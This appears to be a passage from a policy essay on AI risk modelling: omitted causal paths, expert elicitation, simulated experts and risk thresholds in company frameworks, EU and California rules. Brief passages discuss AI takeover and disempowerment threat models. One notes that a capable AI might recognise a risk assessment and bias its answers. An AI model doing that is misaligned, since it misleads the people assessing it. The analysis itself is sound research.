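Leaving out a path can make the estimated total risk too low and change which policy looks best. Carlsmith's premises, for example, all describe one path, in which AI systems seek power and take it from people. At a workshop on MTAIR's version of the argument, research fellows said it was hard to separate takeover from structural risk, meaning rapid technological or social change that ends in catastrophe without any single culprit. They worried that a graph about power-seeking AI makes survival seem to depend only on avoiding a takeover. They also found that $1 trillion of damage was a poor fit as a stage in some takeovers, such as a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure.

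Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a route of this wider kind. The scenario assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. In this scenario, AI still causes many harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, lower wages and more concentrated wealth. These harms worsen one another until together they amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to study, and lists the systemic disempowerment of humanity among the dangers to take seriously.

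The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model contains only a takeover path, with a 5% chance. A second team adds gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions, and gives it 8%. If the two paths are independent, the chance of at least one of them is one minus the chance of avoiding both. Murray and colleagues use the same formula for alternative attack paths:

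1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.08) = 0.126, or 12.6%

Now compare two policies that cost the same. One halves the chance of takeover and the other halves the chance of gradual disempowerment.

| | Model with takeover only | Model with both paths |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 5% | 12.6% |
| Halve the chance of takeover | 2.5% | 10.3% |
| Halve the chance of gradual disempowerment | 5% | 8.8% |

The policy against gradual disempowerment is a waste of money in the smaller model but the better use of it in the larger one, although nobody has changed their mind about takeover. A minister who saw only the left-hand column could not know this.

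The result also depends on whether the two paths are independent. A race between AI companies could easily make both more likely. With the same 5% chance of takeover and 8% chance of people losing their influence, the total could be as high as 13% if the two catastrophes never happen together, or as low as 8% if a takeover happens only in futures where people are already losing their influence. In that case, halving the chance of takeover would not lower the total. Drawing the two paths without an arrow between them is an assumption about how they are related, which the modeller may not notice making.

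Bales's argument depends on such connections, because the harms are supposed to do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that mass disinformation and mass unemployment each have a 20% chance of happening, independently, and that either one alone leads to catastrophe 1% of the time. If they do not interact, the total risk of catastrophe is about 0.4%. If the two together lead to catastrophe 20% of the time, the total risk is about 1.1%, and a modeller who studies each harm separately will miss the increase.

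Not every path someone suggests belongs in the model, because anyone can invent a route to disaster and assign it a probability. But modellers should have to give reasons for leaving a path out as well as for including one.

### How the shape of a graph changes its result

Two graphs can describe the same events and still produce different numbers, because people's answers depend on how a question is split into steps. A person with perfectly consistent beliefs would reach the same total however the question was split.

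In practice, splitting an event into more steps tends to lower the probability obtained by multiplying the steps together. Someone who thinks an event is 50% likely and then splits it into five steps has to give each step about 87% on average to get back to 50%. With ten steps, the average has to be 93%. Many people hesitate to go that high on an uncertain question, and a cautious 80% for each step gives 33% with five steps and 11% with ten.

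The effect reverses when the chain leads to safety. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and each has an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 26%. If survival instead requires six things to go right, each with the same 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 74%. The fellows at the MTAIR workshop thought that Carlsmith's version leaned towards optimism for this sort of reason, but they did not want to replace it with one that leaned towards pessimism. It is hard to say which form is more natural. People will list what must go wrong if they expect society to cope, or what must go right if they expect disaster by default.

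Murray and colleagues point out that splitting also has benefits, because experts find narrow questions easier to answer and a detailed model shows which step of an attack is the bottleneck. But they warn that a detailed breakdown will "inevitably miss some real-world possibilities" that an expert might have allowed for in one overall judgement. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for different steps, so that the combined numbers do not describe a coherent scenario. The paper's rule is to stop splitting when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes, which is sensible but takes judgement to apply.

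Feedback is a separate difficulty. Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, but much of what matters about AI involves them. A damaging attack leads companies to spend more on defence, attackers respond by changing their methods, and the next attack does damage somewhere else. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a standard network can't represent this directly. Someone has to remove an arrow to break the loop, and the choice of arrow affects the advice. Suppose that concentrated wealth weakens regulation and weak regulation concentrates wealth further. A graph that keeps only the arrow from wealth to regulation will suggest that stricter rules have no effect on the concentration of wealth.

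Modellers can get round this by giving each variable a separate copy for each year, so that damage in 2027 influences regulation in 2028, which influences damage in 2029. The arrows then always point forward in time, but the model needs many more estimates. With just four yes-or-no variables, each depending on all four in the year before, every step from one year to the next needs 64 probabilities. If no data exist for most of them, the extra realism may be based largely on guesses.

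Variable names can also carry assumptions. Researchers often define "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, such as economic growth far faster than today's or destruction on a vast scale. They usually define "artificial general intelligence" by the range of tasks a system can do. Carlsmith defines APS systems by planning, awareness and skill at tasks that bring power. The arrival of each is a different event, and researchers disagree about which would come first.

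The workshop fellows warned against taking a probability for one of these terms and using it for another. A system might pass every test and still not transform the economy, because companies adopt it slowly or because it can't do some essential physical task. If a graph starts with a single node for transformative AI, whoever fills it in has to make assumptions about adoption and bottlenecks that readers can't adjust separately. The graph would also miss the harm from an AI system that ruined livelihoods in one region without much effect on world growth, because that wouldn't be large enough to count as transformative.

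### The Limits to Growth and the Latin American reply

Critics made similar arguments in the 1970s about computer models of the whole world, and one group of them built its own. In 1970, participants at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro, co-sponsored by the Club of Rome, discussed a model by a group under Meadows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book *The Limits to Growth* (1972) made the model famous. It argued that growth faced physical limits and that avoiding catastrophe meant curbing both population and the world economy.

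Several Latin Americans at the meeting rejected the basic assumptions and asked the Fundación Bariloche, a research foundation in Argentina, to build an alternative. Enrique Oteiza was one of them. In the reissue of the group's book by Herrera, Scolnick and colleagues (2004), *¿Catastrofe o Nueva Sociedad?* ("Catastrophe or New Society?"), he recalls that most of the Latin American guests reacted the same way, though they came from different disciplines and had not conferred beforehand.

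In Oteiza's account, the MIT model set natural resources and the environment against a growing population. Rich countries were already using a very large share of the resources. But because the modellers projected the existing world order forward, a fairer division could not appear among the solutions. That left zero economic growth in rich countries and population control in poor ones. Oteiza helped to found the rival project, so this is a critic's description.

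The Bariloche group asked instead whether the world had enough resources to meet everyone's basic needs if societies organised themselves to do so. Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) therefore modelled food, housing, education and other needs, and projected up to 2060 the growth and transfers between countries needed to meet them. They concluded that the main obstacles were social and political, and lay in the distribution of power between and within countries.

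| | *The Limits to Growth*, as Oteiza describes it | The Bariloche model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where do present trends lead? | Can everyone's basic needs be met? |
| Main constraint | Exhaustible resources and a damaged environment | The distribution of power |
| World order | Continues as it is | Changes to serve equality |
| Remedy | Less growth and fewer births | Redistribution and production for basic needs |

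The group did not claim that its own model was neutral. Its abstract in Bruckmann (1976), *Latin American World Model*, states that any long-term forecast is "based on a view of the world rooted in a particular value system". Forecasters who extend present trends also take a position, since they assume that the present order and its values will last. The group therefore called the usual distinction between models that project and models that prescribe "essentially fallacious".

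This goes a little too far. A projection can turn out wrong in a way that a goal can't, so readers need to know which of the two a model offers. The two models also don't refute each other. Even if resources would suffice in an equal world, as the Bariloche group argued, that was no evidence that such a world was coming, and a warning about present trends could still be correct. The group did show that a competent modeller could start from an assumption other than scarcity.

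The alternative model had some influence. Oteiza quotes the researcher Ian Miles, who credits the group with giving the basic-needs approach its first push, and measures of basic needs later became common in development policy. Oteiza also blames dictatorship and censorship in Argentina for a long delay in publishing the book in the Spanish-speaking world. According to the later reassessment *Resignifying “the old” and reconfiguring “the new”*, people recognise the model only as the ideological counterpart of *The Limits to Growth*. Its builders were unusually open about their values, but the model they criticised is still better known.

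The precedent is less encouraging as an example of democracy. A committee of seven proposed the basic hypotheses and variables in 1971, and Oteiza notes that its members had all done postgraduate work abroad, in rich countries. The project also depended on outside money, first from the Club of Rome itself and then from a Canadian development agency. It gave a voice to a region that the first model had treated as a problem to manage, but only through a small group of specialists.

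AI risk models would benefit from a similar challenge. A graph that treats competition between AI companies as fixed can only show how to make that competition safer. If it included variables for who owns the systems and who shares in the profits, it could also show whether changing those would reduce the risk.

### Data limits or a worldview?

Modellers have a good reply to much of this. Every model has to leave out most things, and a graph with a node for each possible harm would be impossible to fill in or understand. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare mix of skills. When data are poor, extra variables may add only the appearance of accuracy. An omission is therefore weak evidence of ideology, and critics who assume an ideological motive will often be wrong.

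But a shortage of data does not explain every gap. Governments publish plenty of statistics on jobs and wages, yet Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for labour market disruption, because that harm is diffuse and builds up through cascading effects. The method suits risks with an identifiable actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. This limit is reasonable in a tool, but when a government adopts the tool as its general account of AI risk, leaving out slow harms becomes a value judgement.

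One way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether modellers apply the same standard to what they include as to what they leave out. Nobody has data on past AI takeovers, so if a team estimates takeover from expert judgement but says it left out gradual disempowerment for lack of data, that cannot be the real reason. The team may have another good reason, such as a clearer idea of how a takeover would work, but it should state that reason.

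A quick calculation can also show whether an omission matters. In the two-path example, the policy against the second path becomes the better one once that path's chance exceeds 5%, so the modeller does not need to know that the chance is exactly 8%. The modeller can enter a wide range, say 1% to 15%, and report that the ranking of the policies depends on where in that range the true value lies. This takes minutes and requires no new data, so the cost of collecting data is hardly a reason to skip it.

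It also helps if modellers say in advance what evidence would persuade them to add a variable. If that evidence appears and they still leave the variable out, their original reason for omitting it looks less credible. Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether a network covers the whole risk or lacks key variables, and they expect modellers to revise its structure as well as its numbers.

The most demanding test is to give the same evidence to a second team with a different outlook, much as happened by accident after the Rio meeting. If the evidence requires an omission, both teams should make it. If they omit different things, the evidence did not settle the matter, though the disagreement alone won't show which team is right.

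Even a real shortage of data may have political causes. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports, an important source for their kind of network, may exaggerate threats such as phishing because fear helps sell security products. Companies pay to count attacks on companies, but if nobody has paid to count what happens to blackmailed teenagers or to workers whose wages fall, a modeller can truthfully say that the numbers do not exist. Better modelling cannot supply the missing data, so someone with a budget has to decide that those people are worth counting.

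## Choosing whose estimates fill the model

A modeller who needs a number for something nobody has counted has to ask people for their estimates. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking. The modeller chooses the experts, words the questions, lets the experts react to each other's reasoning, and combines their answers into one estimate.

### From a question to a probability

Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") to fill in their cyberattack models. They look for people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. A typical question is how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if it has full access to an AI that can solve one particular test task but nothing harder. The team defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Without such details, two experts might give different numbers only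 because they understood the question differently.

Each expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Naming the extremes makes people think about how they could be wrong, which reduces overconfidence. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. Skilled forecasters join the discussion to question the experts' reasons, since someone can know a lot about malware and still be bad at estimating probabilities.

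In a Delphi study, the other common method, the experts never meet. They see a summary of everyone's ratings and anonymous written reasons, and can then change their own ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the rest, but the experts can't question each other directly about their reasons.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. A result from one reviewer is weak evidence, but other modellers could copy the test with little effort.

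### How an average can hide two camps

If six experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and five put it at 40%, the mean is 19%, a figure that none of them believes. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 6%. If a rule required a pause at 10%, the choice among these methods would decide whether the pause happened. Inviting one worried expert in place of one sceptic could also decide it, because the median would move from 1% to 40%.

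Multiplying averages understates the number of successful attacks if attempts and success rates rise together, but it can overstate the number if one falls as the other rises. Say one expert expects 200 attempts with a 1% success rate, and another expects 20 attempts with a 10% success rate. Both expect two successful attacks. A modeller who averages the attempts and the success rates separately gets 110 attempts with a 5.5% success rate, or about six successful attacks, about three times what either expert expects.

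Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run of their simulation from the same expert. This keeps each expert's view of the world intact, and the spread of results will show two peaks if the experts fall into two camps. Readers will see those peaks only if the modeller publishes the whole spread and not just its average.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had 272 participants from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form.

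The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The 24 risks came from an MIT database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

For the five years to 2030, the experts spread 100 points across the study's five levels of harm for each risk. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario with no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The team deliberately kept that description short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

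The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts who claimed the field | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
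| False information | 71 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it stayed above 10% for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. It was at least 5% for all 24. Adding these figures up would not give the probability of at least one disaster, because one disaster could count under several headings. The team did not ask about that probability.

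The figures summarise experts' beliefs, but summaries can easily omit that. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" and attributes this to experts' judgement only in the next sentence.

The averages also hide groups of experts who disagree with each other. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' middle scores were similar but that they disagreed sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI, than about risks like cybercrime. On misaligned AI, one participant doubted that any AI tool was advanced enough to create its own goals, while another thought severe harm remained probable even with safeguards.

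### Who sat on the panel

Of the 272 experts, 211 gave a region. Among those, 43.1% were from North America, 36.0% from Europe, 8.1% from Asia and 7.1% from Oceania. Three people (1.4%) were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two (0.9%) were from Africa. Since 61 experts gave no region, people from North America and Europe could make up anywhere from 61% to 84% of the whole panel.

Universities employed 44.9% of those who named an employer, governments 5.3% and leading AI companies 4.0%. Men made up 68.4% of those who gave their gender. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and note that in some surveys of AI researchers, 90% of respondents were men. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that asking people only about their own field may raise the estimates further.

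The panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk. It judged AI users and "affected stakeholders" the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders are members of the public, consumers, and employees subject to AI decisions. The panel gave them little responsibility for dealing with the risks, usually 2 or 3 out of 5, and assigned most of it to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

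The people the panel considered most exposed therefore had almost no way to join it. A call-centre worker who had lost a job to a chatbot, for example, would have met neither entry requirement. The panel did share some of these people's experience, since every expert is also a member of the public and probably uses AI.

### Why experts disagree with each other

Experts may also disagree because they picture AI differently. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

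People who knew the ideas of AI safety research were more likely to be in the second group. For example, among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about catastrophic risk comes from not knowing the research.

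The evidence for that explanation is weak. People who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so their worry could explain their knowledge. Knowing another such idea, "instrumental convergence", had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also gave each participant one of four short passages at random, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story. Opinions barely changed whichever passage people read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had more effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

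The survey is more useful as a warning that recruitment can affect the estimates. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. Still, a modeller who recruits at a safety workshop will probably get higher risk estimates than one who recruits at a general machine-learning conference.

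Forecasters are another possible source of estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in prediction contests. Saeri and colleagues still chose specialists, because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalists lack. Participants at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain questions, but doubted they could on new and highly technical ones. A good record of predicting elections and wars is some evidence of judgement, but it doesn't show that someone can predict a kind of disaster that has never happened.

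### Experts and the public

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked adults and AI experts in the United States the same questions to learn how their views differed. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 adults with those of 1,013 experts who had written papers for, or spoken at, at least one of 21 AI conferences.

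| Statement | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
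| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |

The experts were far more optimistic overall, but they shared several of the public's specific worries. Most people in both groups were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

The public sample is more representative than the expert sample. Pew recruits its public panel by random sampling of home addresses and weights the answers to match the adult population. No reliable list of AI experts exists to weight against, so the expert figures describe only those who answered. Both surveys predate much of the recent progress in AI, and opinions may have shifted since.

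The rows in the table show different kinds of disagreement. Whether there will be fewer truck drivers is a question of fact, and in 20 years one group will turn out to be closer to the truth. Both groups could be right about personal benefit, because people who build AI may well gain from it while many others lose. Concern about job losses combines a forecast with a view about how much those losses matter.

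A survey could test whether experts and the public differ in concern because they forecast different outcomes. It could ask both groups how bad it would be if AI removed a fifth of all jobs within ten years. If their answers were similar, the gap in concern would come mostly from different forecasts. If their answers still differed, better forecasts would not close the gap.

Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in their own results. They regard disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it, but they regard disagreement about who is responsible as largely about values. For example, more data will not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI systems do.

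| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | What specialists still dispute after reading each other's reasons | Whether their probabilities are right |
| Survey of beliefs (Field) | Which opinions go together | Which opinion, if any, causes another |
| Matched surveys (McClain and colleagues) | How far experts and the public differ | Whether facts, values or circumstances explain the gap |
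| Forecasting contest | Who predicts well, once the outcomes are known | Who is right about events without precedent |

### Language models as simulated experts

Good experts are scarce and slow, so some modellers have started to use language models instead. Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented cybersecurity specialists. One was a practical, stealth-focused "red team operator", someone companies pay to attack their own systems. For each question, the model first described how an AI able to solve the test task could help an attacker. It then set a plausible range, checked for over- and underconfidence, and gave an estimate with reasons. The team averaged the five estimates.

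In the team's tests, the simulated experts gave higher risk estimates for more capable AI and responded sensibly when the team made the attacker stronger or the defences weaker. Their estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the team swapped one test of AI ability for a similar one. These results show that the method is consistent, but they don't show that its estimates are accurate.

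The comparison with people was less clear. The simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, so anyone who trusted the other group would have less reason to trust the software. In a separate comparison of expected harm, the simulated experts gave much lower estimates than the human experts of how useful AI systems with top scores on a hacking test would be to attackers. If the humans were right, the software would understate the risk.

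Five characters played by one language model are not five independent opinions. When the errors of *n* experts have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging multiplies the typical error by √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*]. For five independent people, *r* is 0 and the error falls by 55%. If the five characters share nearly all their mistakes, with *r* at 0.9, it falls by only 4%. The real correlation could be lower, but giving the characters different job titles doesn't guarantee that.

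Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which they call "epistemic circularity". The tool that estimates the danger of AI is built the same way as the systems it assesses, so it may share their blind spots. A more capable system might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because there are few real catastrophes to check the estimates against.

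Human experts can have conflicts of interest too. Nine members of the Delphi panel worked for leading AI companies, and nobody suggests this makes the study worthless. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing simulated experts rigorously and combining them with human judgement, rather than banning them. This seems right for a first draft of a model or finding out which estimates matter most. It is much harder to defend when an estimate will trigger a rule, because an employee with a conflict of interest can at least disclose it and answer questions about it.

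Language models can match or beat skilled human forecasters on some questions, but Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust the models less because they lack human experts' institutional standing. Even accurate software would leave the people affected without a say. Simulated experts may also reproduce the gaps in a human panel. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which language models leaned towards contexts that appear often in their training data, which are unlikely to include AI risk in rural Africa.

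### Would a more representative panel change the results?

Even extreme disagreement between regions would leave a substantial estimated risk. Africa and Latin America have about 27% of the world's people but supplied only five of the 211 experts who gave a region. If their share of the panel rose to 27%, and all of their experts thought dangerous AI capabilities had no chance of causing a catastrophe, the average estimate for that risk would fall from 21.5% to about 16%. If they all put the chance at 50%, the average would rise to about 29%.

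Results close to a cut-off are more fragile. The same exercise would lower false information from 12.8% to about 9%, so it would no longer be among the risks of at least 10% in the study's headline. The order at the top could also change, because the first three risks tie on average severity at 3.49 out of 5.

Gender is easier to check, because McClain and colleagues report how male and female experts differ. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. A panel with equal numbers of each would give about 50% instead of the actual 56%, closing only about a sixth of the gap with the public's 17%. Even an all-female panel would be about twice as likely as the public to expect a positive effect. At least on this question, a more diverse group of experts would still not represent the public's views.

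These calculations assume that new members would answer the same questions, but they might want different ones. Saeri and colleagues chose the 24 risks and the harm scale before the first round, so panel members could not add a risk to the list. The results hint that polling a wider group changes priorities. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, but twentieth when only people who said it was their field rated its severity. The two questions differ, so the change in respondents may explain only part of the shift.

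Most of the evidence for a firmer answer is missing. Two African experts are too few to represent the views of African experts, and the Pew survey covered one country and had too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their views separately. It also measured attitudes rather than the probabilities required for a risk graph. A better test would give the same briefing and questions to three groups: the usual specialists, specialists from the missing regions, and members of the public chosen by lot. Each group would estimate the probabilities and then, with those probabilities held fixed, say how serious each outcome would be. If the groups differed only on the second task, modellers could keep their experts for the estimates but would need other people to help choose the harms.

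## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Even if specialists and the public agreed that the chance of a catastrophe was 5%, they could still disagree about whether to halt AI development, because they might differ on how bad it would be to stop unnecessarily or to continue into a disaster. Every risk threshold depends on a judgment about how those two harms compare, even if the people who set it never considered the comparison.

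### Two costs and a threshold

Suppose a government can either pause AI development or let it continue, and a pause would certainly prevent any catastrophe. The government can make two mistakes. Pausing when no catastrophe was coming is a false alarm. Its harm, F, includes lost income and delayed treatments. Continuing when a catastrophe was coming is a miss. Its net harm, M, is the harm from the catastrophe minus the harm a pause would have caused.

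If the probability of catastrophe is p, a pause is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of wrongly continuing is p × M. The government should pause when the second figure is larger:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

p × (F + M) > F

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

| A miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of | Threshold | Does a 5% estimate justify a pause? |
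|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No |
| 9 | 10% | No |
| 19 | 5% | Exactly on the line |
| 99 | 1% | Yes |
| 999 | 0.1% | Yes |

Two people who accept Carlsmith's original 5% estimate can therefore reasonably disagree about a pause if one thinks failing to prevent a catastrophe is 9 times worse than pausing unnecessarily and the other thinks it is 99 times worse. The first would support a pause only if the risk were above 10%, and the second if it were above 1%, so Carlsmith's later revision to more than 10% would lead both to support one. Philosophers discuss this trade-off as inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

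The probability of catastrophe that would justify pausing AI development depends on whose lives count. Suppose that, counting only the eight billion people alive today, a catastrophe would do nine times as much harm as an unnecessary pause. A pause is then justified if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. If 10¹⁶ future people also count, the harm from a catastrophe grows by a factor of 1.25 million and the threshold falls to about 1 in 11 million, so almost any estimate would justify a pause. But someone who thinks a pause could itself deprive humanity of its future would increase their estimate of the harm from pausing by a similar factor, which brings the threshold back to roughly 10%.

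The acceptable level of risk also depends on who bears the costs. If a pause would cost a company $1 billion, and a disaster would cost the world $100 billion, including $10 billion for the company, then the company's threshold for pausing is a 10% chance of disaster and the world's is 1%. But the company's threshold isn't always laxer. If the pause also cost customers $9 billion in benefits that the company couldn't have charged for, the world's threshold would rise to 10% too. Unless the law makes a company bear the same costs as the public, their thresholds will match only by luck.

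The formula also assumes that a pause would always prevent the catastrophe. If it would work only half the time, the threshold doubles, because the same cost brings half the protection. A government therefore needs modellers to estimate both the probability of catastrophe and how much the proposed remedy would reduce it.

### What companies, the EU and California have fixed so far

Companies write their own thresholds partly because governments asked them to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their systems would be intolerable. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to define such thresholds too, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues recount in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors.

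A threshold can take one of three forms. A risk threshold in the narrow sense limits the likelihood and size of harm, as the formula does. A capability threshold limits what a system can do, and a compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train it. Companies mostly use capability thresholds because risk estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters can vary too widely to set a clear limit. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and note that capability tests can contain an unstated tolerance for risk.

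OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each capability that could cause "severe harm". It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

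Some of these thresholds are quite exact. One test for Critical in AI self-improvement is whether AI lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The acceptable level of remaining risk is much vaguer, because safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Readers might strongly disagree about whether a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of thousands of deaths to 1 in 1,000 would meet that standard.

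An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. The company's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also takes feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government when it assesses risks. The people who would bear the harm are represented only through that government. The criteria in OpenAI's framework also give priority to sudden harms. A slow, reversible harm, such as a gradual loss of jobs, doesn't qualify for the closest tracking, however many people it affects.

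Other AI companies also have such documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, compared eight AI companies with EU standards and listed safety frameworks from five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

These standards are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the commitments, ten of which concern safety and security and apply to makers of the most advanced models. The fourth of these requires signatories to specify criteria for acceptable risk, judge their model against them, and use the result to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using it.

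According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the provider must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based on what the model can do. It should release the model only when every systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks from such models, is at an acceptable level. The provider itself decides what level is acceptable. One company could promise to keep the chance of a disaster below 1% and another to keep the chance of the same disaster below 0.001%, and both would have acceptance criteria.

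Fixing the criteria in advance still helps, because it makes them harder for a company to relax when a rival releases a better product. The EU's AI Office can also see the criteria, because signatories must send it their framework and report on each model before putting it on the market. The Office does not have to treat adherence to the Code as conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. The public may see less, because companies publish only summaries, and only "as necessary".

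The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes an introductory recital that providers should take account of stakeholders likely to be affected by the model. This duty is fairly weak because the commitment on acceptable risk mentions only the signatories. A company could consult affected people and still choose the level of risk it had already planned.

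A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment, which covers theft and unauthorised release, if a more capable model is already free to download. This makes sense, because few thieves would steal the weaker model. But it also means that whenever a stronger model becomes free to download, the Code automatically requires less of developers with weaker models, although nobody has asked the public whether it accepts more risk.

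California's SB 53 sets a minimum size for a catastrophe but no limit on how probable one may be. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and large developers publish thresholds they have chosen themselves. The law doesn't forbid them to release a model that crosses those thresholds.

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold has quickly become outdated because better algorithms have reduced the computation needed to train advanced models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. On those figures, these models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

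### Khlaaf and Myers West on who used to decide

For decades, engineers have dealt with the question of how safe is safe enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI developers have pushed aside the answers other industries reached. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and their main concern is military use of AI.

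Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a founder of risk analysis, separated risk tolerance, or how much risk a society will put up with, from the risk threshold at which someone must act. He thought that technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk, and that a society that also lets them make the decision shows signs of autocracy.

Starr also distinguished two ways of adding up harm. On an individual scale, one person disabled for a year counts as more harm than 365 people disabled for a day each, because each further day is worse for that person. A societal scale covers events that harm many people at once. Starr believed that autocracies and armies rely too heavily on the societal scale because they want to protect the regime, while democracies use a mixture of the two. Whoever picks the scale also changes M in the formula, which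 changes the threshold.

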